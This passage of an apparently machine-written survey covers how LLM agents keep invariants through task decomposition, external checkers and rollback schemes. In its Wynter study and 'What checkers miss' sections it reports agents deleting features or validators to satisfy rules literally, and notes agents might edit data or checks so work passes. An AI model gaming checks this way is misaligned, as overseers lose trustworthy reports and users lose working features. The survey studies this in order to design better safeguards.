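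With GPT-4, MAP raised success on the Tower of Hanoi from 11% to 74%. It scored 95% on finding four-step paths through a network, compared with 50% for the best alternative. It made no invalid moves, while up to 31% of the moves made by other methods were invalid. The rules for moving disks are invariants of the puzzle, so a separate role helped the system keep them here. However, the Monitor is also a language model, and the puzzle's few rules are easy to state.

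GPT-4 dates from 2023. The team also reports good results for MAP with Llama 70B, but we can't tell from either model what the roles would add to a current one. In Pushkin and Abbé's experiments, o4-mini rarely made mistakes on individual Tower of Hanoi moves once it had the strategy.

### A fresh context for each subproblem

Recursive language models divide a long input instead of a plan. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab store the whole prompt as a variable in a Python session. The main model initially receives only basic facts about the prompt, such as its length and opening words. It writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and calls a language model on any number of them. The results go into other variables, and the main model receives only short excerpts of what the code prints.

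*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a related scheme that uses a stack of frames. The model reads only the top frame, which contains the current subproblem. When the model finishes that subproblem, it returns only the answer to the frame below. This resembles the inductive scratchpad of Abbe and colleagues, which also removes old text.

The table gives GPT-5's scores, out of 100, on four benchmarks. CodeQA contains questions about code repositories, and BrowseComp-Plus contains questions whose answers depend on several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires labelling and combining nearly every line of the input, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing nearly every pair of entries.

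| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Prompt in a variable, no calls on pieces | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Prompt in a variable, calls on pieces | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

Some inputs were too long for GPT-5's context window, which explains the zero. The comparison with summaries is not quite fair, because the much smaller GPT-5-nano wrote them. On the first two benchmarks, most of the gain came from keeping the text outside the context window. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 64 and 94 on those benchmarks when it could read the text from a file.

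OOLONG-Pairs comes closest to testing a global property, since the answer depends on how entries relate to one another. Summaries were useless for it, and OpenCode scored 4.8 even with the file. The recursive model could write a loop that visited every pair, and allowing three levels of calls raised its score to 76. An agent could similarly check the billing rule by writing code that collects every import and follows the import chains.

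More calls can also cause problems. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reproduces the method with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and reports redundant calls, long delays and sharply rising token use.

### A million correct moves

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. MAKER split the task into single moves, and each call to the model returned one move and the resulting position. It discarded answers with warning signs, such as the wrong format, and repeated the question until one answer led every other by k votes.

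If the model gives the right answer with probability p and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the vote is correct with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

Suppose p, the chance of getting a single move right, is 99%. Without voting, the chance of getting a million moves right is practically zero. If the winning move must lead by three votes, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a million moves, which gives a 34% chance of finishing without an error. A lead of four raises that to about 99%. Relatively small models without special training in reasoning were good enough.

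The method works only if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong answer at every step. If p is 20%, requiring a four-vote lead reduces the chance of a correct result to 0.4%. The hardest Checkers Jumping moves in Pushkin and Abbé's experiments did not meet this condition.

People also defined in advance what counts as a step, wrote the template that turns each position into a prompt, and wrote the software that extracts the move and next position from the reply. Meyerson and colleagues say that their work concerns execution, and they leave open how a system could find a good way to divide the task by itself. The result shows that a model with a small error rate can maintain a known rule over a very long task, given the right harness, but not that the model could have designed that harness.

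### Whether stronger models still need the modules

Comparisons of the same component on weaker and stronger models provide mixed evidence for the common objection that better models will make such components unnecessary.

In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had six models build a task-management program from the same architecture specification in five formats, ranging from ordinary prose to typed code interfaces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the programs on a ten-point scale. Sonnet 4.6's own average scores differed by 0.17 points between its best and worst formats, compared with 0.83 to 2.42 points for the four weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash implemented 33% of the required web addresses when given prose and 100% when given typed interfaces.

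But having a specification at all raised Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.34 points. Part of that gain probably comes from the grading, which rewards keeping to the specified design. The result still makes sense, because a stronger model needs less help understanding a rule but cannot follow one it hasn't been given.

Within the narrow range of models tested, FLARE was no less useful with stronger models. It raised GPT-4o's score on CWQ by 15.4 points in one harness and 10.2 in the other, compared with 11.2 and 8.1 for Llama 8B. Recursive calls seem to require a capable model. The small Qwen3-8B struggled with them until Zhang, Kraska and Khattab trained it on 1,000 examples, which improved its results by a median of 28%.

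Evidence from newer models is also mixed. More elaborate harnesses did not help in BOBA-Bench, but the Fermat project succeeded only after it moved to a new platform and harness. Components that help a model reason are likely to lose value as models improve, while those that supply missing information, such as an unwritten rule or the work of other agents, should remain useful for longer.

### When splitting a task hides the invariant

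Each call in the Tower of Hanoi could work alone because the current position contained everything needed to choose the next move. But many invariants connect facts that a natural division of the task would separate. Suppose a planner splits the web shop's cancellation between an agent for orders and an agent for stock. The first is asked to "delete this order and refund the customer", does this, and returns "done". The second receives no request because nobody mentioned stock. The records now add up to 95, even though every agent completed its assigned work.

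A recursive harness makes this easier to miss, since the parent receives only the child's answer and not the details the child read. A larger context window for each agent would not help, because the missing fact is in another agent's context.

Canedo's program had a similar problem in its design. Its rules barred the comment, task and notification services from calling one another directly. When somebody comments on a task, the program has to notify the person assigned to it, but the comment service has no information about who that is. Sonnet 4.6 had trouble with this under every format, even though a single agent wrote the whole program and had the full specification. Some versions used improvised workarounds, and some silently broke the rule. In the best versions, the router, which receives each request, passed along the missing information when it created the comment.

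The same remedy works for the cancellation. If the planner gives both agents the stock rule and requires the orders agent to return "5 units released", the stock agent has the information it needs to follow the rule. But the planner must first recognise that a cancellation affects stock, which the original developer missed.

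## Adding verification: checks outside the model

An agent can keep the web shop's stock rule without reasoning about stock if its harness rejects every change that makes the sum wrong. Such designs extend the generate-and-check loop from formal verification to other work. The model proposes a change, a checker tests it against written rules, and the harness reports any failure so the model can fix the change.

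The rule is guaranteed to stay true because it meets the two conditions that define an invariant: it holds at the start, and the harness accepts only changes that keep it true. This guarantee doesn't depend on whether the model understands the rule, has forgotten it or is guessing. The model's ability only affects how fast the work gets done. If a share q of its proposals pass and the attempts are independent, it needs 1/q attempts on average, so a model that gets the cancel function right one time in four needs about four attempts.

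The guarantee holds only if someone has written the rule down, every change goes through the checker, and the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a change that breaks the rule. The solvers that checked loop invariants met these conditions, but few checkers for ordinary software do.

### Models propose and critics decide

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models can neither plan nor verify plans by themselves. It treats models as a source of approximate knowledge and candidate plans, which other software must check.

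They argue, partly on theoretical grounds, that a model cannot be doing principled reasoning because it takes the same amount of time on each token however hard the question is. They dismiss chain of thought as a change to the original prompt. That dismissal is weak, because chain of thought provably extends what a transformer can compute.

Kambhampati and colleagues' experiments were more persuasive at the time. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. GPT-4o solved 213 of 600 problems in Blocks World, where the task is to restack blocks one at a time. It solved none in Mystery Blocks World, which has the same structure but misleading names for the actions and objects. Changing the names doesn't affect conventional planning programs, so the researchers inferred that the models were recalling plans rather than working them out. Asking GPT-4 to criticise its own answers to a colouring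 puzzle lowered its score, because it failed to recognise correct answers and replaced them.

In the LLM-Modulo framework, the model proposes a plan and critics examine it. Hard critics check correctness, such as whether each action is possible at its point in the plan. Soft critics judge style and may themselves be language models. The system returns a plan only if every hard critic accepts it, so its plans are as sound as those critics. People don't take part in proposing or checking plans, but they approve the domain description that the critics rely on and help complete vague requests.

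With a plan-checking program called VAL as the critic, success rose to 82% on Blocks World within 15 rounds and to 70% on a delivery problem, but reached only about 10% on Mystery Blocks World. The system returned only plans that VAL had approved, so it failed when the model never proposed a valid one.

### The same planning tests with newer models

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on PlanBench, the collection that includes Mystery Blocks World. It tested each model alone and in a system where the model only describes the problem in PDDL, a formal planning language, and a conventional planner finds the plan.

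| PlanBench test | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Mystery Blocks World | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics with obscured names | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

The smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% alone on these tests, compared with 28% for GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4's low scores may be due more to its settings than to its ability. Gemini did not need the planner.

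PlanBench is also easy by current standards, since its Blocks World problems have at most five blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used up to 477 blocks and added seven other types of problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, while the best conventional planner solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini still solved 231. It often recognised four of the eight problem types from their structure alone, but on the four it never recognised, its total fell only from 141 to 134. GPT-5's overall total fell further, from 205 to 152, though one of its valid plans had 1,729 steps.

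Language models can now plan, but their plans are still worth checking. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues relied on VAL to tell valid plans from invalid ones.

### Turning written rules into checks

A planning puzzle comes with complete formal rules, whereas a software project may only have an instruction file in ordinary language. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a system that converts such files into executable checks. It would handle the shop's billing rule like this:

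1. ContextCov extracts the rule together with the headings above it, since an instruction under "Backend" may not apply to the web pages. A language model rewrites it as a sentence that makes sense alone.
2. A language model decides what kind of check the rule needs.
3. A coding agent writes a short program that searches the import graph, a map with a node for every module and an arrow for every import.
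4. While an agent works on the shop, ordinary software rebuilds the graph from the import lines, runs the program and reports any violation.

To check the billing rule, the program would start at each web page, follow the arrows, and report the path from checkout through orders and discounts to billing. This is the REACHABILITY problem again, but a graph program solves it easily.

Sharma applied ContextCov to instruction files for 12 open-source Python projects.

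| What the check examines | Number of checks |
|---|---|
| Commands the agent runs | 296 |
| Patterns in the code | 241 |
| Structure, such as imports and file locations | 158 |
| Design principles, judged by a language model | 93 |

Ordinary code can therefore run 88% of the checks. The other 12% depend on a model's judgment, so they only produce warnings. One such rule, from Microsoft's editor VS Code, forbids one component from changing another through the other's storage keys. An import graph isn't enough to check this rule because it doesn't show which component a key belongs to.

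The 88% is probably too high for real instruction files. A language model wrote the files for this study, partly from settings that existing tools already enforced. In Ghimire and Damian's study of files written for real projects, only about half of the sentences containing a dependency rule were precise enough to check.

GPT-5.2 then attempted 300 bug reports from these projects under three conditions, with up to five rounds of feedback in the last two.

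| Feedback | Patches that broke no rule | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the instruction file | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Criticism from a language model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The middle column is biased toward ContextCov because those scores come from ContextCov's own checks. The number of bugs fixed is a fairer measure because it comes from the benchmark's tests. ContextCov's advantage on that measure was smaller but still statistically significant. At the least, enforcing the rules did not stop the agent from fixing bugs.

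### Repairing a defect or deleting the feature

Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested whether agents fix violations of project rules better when a checker points them out. She planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Three Claude models either reviewed each pull request alone or received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. The findings gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair. Each model made five attempts per pull request in each condition. A repair counted only if the defect was gone, the code compiled and the new feature was still there.

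| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings | Feature removed alone | Feature removed with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (small) | 26% | 69% | 13 of 125 runs | 7 of 125 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 46% | 90% | 31 of 125 | 2 of 125 |
| Fable 5.1 (large) | 45% | 93% | 44 of 125 | 0 of 125 |

The findings helped all three models by similar amounts, so using a larger model did not remove the need for them. They helped most where the code did not reveal the rule, and the models could usually make the repair once they knew what was wrong. Without findings, the models repaired the defect in 44 of 45 runs when it was visible in the code, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. On architecture rules, they made the repair in 5 to 19 of 45 runs without findings and 35 to 45 with them. These counts are from before Wynter checked whether the code compiled.

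The experiment does not isolate the value of checking, because agents also learned from the findings about rules they might never have seen. CodeAssure already had each project's rules, including the types Wynter planted, and Wynter works for the company that makes CodeAssure. Reviews by GitHub Copilot, which had no custom rules, did not significantly change the repair rate.

Removing the feature satisfied the instruction to fix any problems the pull request introduced, but only literally. If Wynter had checked only that the defect was gone, Fable's success rate alone would have been 80% instead of 45%. CodeAssure normally also reports deleted files as a problem. With that report switched off, Haiku removed the feature in 19 runs, Sonnet in 29 and Fable in 17.

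Wynter also included five pull requests with no defect. Working alone, Sonnet and Fable changed the code in all 25 of their runs, and Haiku did so in 16. Fable deleted the feature in five of its runs. None of the models changed anything when the checker reported no problems, but they had been instructed to fix the checker's findings, and there were none.

### Undoing a cancellation that breaks the stock rule

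A harness can reject a code change before anyone uses it. But an agent that cancels an order acts on a payment service, a database and an e-mail system, and each action may take effect immediately. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the saga, an older database technique that pairs each action Tᵢ with a compensating action Cᵢ that reverses its effects. If action Tⱼ fails, the system undoes the completed actions in reverse order by running Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁.

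For the order of 5 units, a correct saga might look like this:

| Action | How to undo it | In stock | On order | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund the customer | Charge the customer again | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Delete the order | Restore the order | 70 | 25 | 95 |
| Add 5 units to stock | Take 5 units out of stock | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Send a confirmation e-mail | Impossible | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The sum is briefly wrong after the second action, which is acceptable because the group of actions is unfinished. If the agent forgets to restock, a check just before the e-mail shows a sum of 95. The system then restores the order and charges the customer again, which brings the sum back to 100. The cancellation has failed, but the failure is visible and no units are missing from the records.

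Undoing an action can also fail, for example if the customer's bank refuses the new charge. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that an error message does not prove that an action had no effect. A refund that appears to have failed may have gone through, and trying again would then pay the customer twice.

With a saga, other users can also see the unfinished state. Suppose the agent returns the order's 5 units to stock first, which brings the stock to 75, and then fails to delete the order. Before the system can undo the restocking, another customer orders 72 units. Removing the 5 units again leaves −2 in stock and 102 on order. The sum is 100 again, but the shop has sold two units it doesn't have.

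Chang and Geng's evidence consists of a few worked scheduling problems with models from early 2025. In one, a traffic accident disrupts the plans for a wedding. DeepSeek R1's new plan sent a driver to the airport at 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM keeps a permanent log of completed actions so that a new plan cannot rewrite them. However, language models do the validation, so SagaLLM lacks the guarantee of a sound checker.

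Later designs rely more on ordinary code. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) criticise SagaLLM for depending on a model to find the compensating actions and write the code that runs them. Their system reads the log and runs the compensating actions itself. It asks a model to identify a compensating action only if developers have not specified one. On complex problems, this took far less time and fewer tokens than recovery planned by a model. But if the system finds no way to undo an action, it assumes there is nothing to undo, even when the action has an effect that cannot be reversed, such as sending an e-mail.

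*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds back irreversible actions, such as sending e-mails, until the whole group of actions is ready to take effect. Developers can add their own check at that point, and the stock rule would go there. In a test with 500 valid and 500 invalid e-mails, Atomix sent all the valid ones and none of the invalid ones.

GPT-4.1 also handled retail customer-service tasks in a test where each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. With Atomix, it completed 57% of the tasks cleanly. Restoring a saved checkpoint and replaying the work reached 53%, while six other alternatives, including an ordinary saga, reached at most 7%. Atomix depends on correct labels. If a developer mislabels the e-mail tool as reversible, the message goes out at once.

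### What checkers miss

Nine free code-analysis tools with standard settings, which lacked the project's rules, found only 8 of the 31 defects in Wynter's study. No general-purpose tool would contain the web shop's stock rule either.

A checker can also enforce the wrong rule. People reviewed 384 violations that ContextCov had reported in existing code and found that about one in six was a false alarm. ContextCov is designed to interpret ambiguous instructions strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three competing tools everywhere, even if the developer meant only one folder. Sharma argues that developers can correct such errors by rewriting the instruction, but an unattended agent may instead change correct code to satisfy the check.

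Incomplete findings from a checker can also make a model's repairs worse. One of Wynter's pull requests broke four calls to the same function, but CodeAssure reported only one. Haiku then fixed only that call in four of five runs, although it had repaired all four in every run when it worked alone.

Agents can satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose, and blocking one way of doing this may leave others open. Two Python pull requests broke a layering rule because a validator, a piece of code that rejects bad data, used a forbidden import. In 21 runs the agent deleted the validator but kept the file, which satisfied the layering rule and passed the check for deleted files. In the web shop, an agent told that the sum is 95 instead of 100 could change the number of units received to 95. Preventing this requires another rule, such as one that allows only a delivery to change that number.

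Checks add cost and time, though they can cost less than using a larger model. CodeAssure's findings raised Sonnet's average cost per pull request from $0.06 to $0.17, but Sonnet then repaired twice as many runs as Fable did alone, which cost $0.91. ContextCov increased the average time per task from 328 to 422 seconds.

Some properties can't be stated precisely. A developer may want a "clean" architecture without being able to define one. Even an exact rule covers only the data available to the software. If five units are stolen from the warehouse, the stock rule still holds in the database, and someone has to count the stock on the shelves to find the loss.

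### Checks that models write themselves

Models already write much of this structure. They wrote ContextCov's checks and the formal descriptions that raised GPT-5.4's score on Mystery Blocks World from 33% to 100%. In a travel-planning trial by Kambhampati and colleagues, a model with light human supervision also listed the kinds of critic a plan would need.

Writing a check can help even a model that often overlooks the rule. An agent that considers the stock rule in 95% of its changes will probably still miss it at least once in 20 changes. If it writes a correct test at the start, the test covers every later change, including those by agents that have never read the rule. A person can also review the test once instead of reviewing all 20 changes.

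ContextCov offers some evidence for this. Claude Opus 4.5 powered both the agent that wrote the final checks and the critic whose comments did not help. It was apparently more useful when it turned rules into code in advance than when it judged each patch. However, the two kinds of feedback also differed in other ways, such as how precisely they located a fault.

A model's proofs are easier to trust than its tests, because a proof checker such as Lean verifies the proof, so people need to examine only the statement it proves. Tests have no equivalent checker, and in BOBA-Bench, passing the agents' own tests was little indication that their work was correct. Models were also poor at reviewing finished work. Writing the tests from the shop's rules before anyone writes the function makes the tests and the code less likely to omit the same thing. The agent must also be unable to edit the checks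 later, which is why Wynter made the projects' rule files read-only.

In all these trials, the rules were already in a prompt, a document or a checker's settings. Without being given the stock rule, an agent would have to find it in the shop's data, decide that it is a requirement rather than a coincidence, and write a test for it before changing the cancel function. Sapunov's agents found most of the planted constraints in unfamiliar code, but they had examples of what to look for and did not have to enforce what they found.
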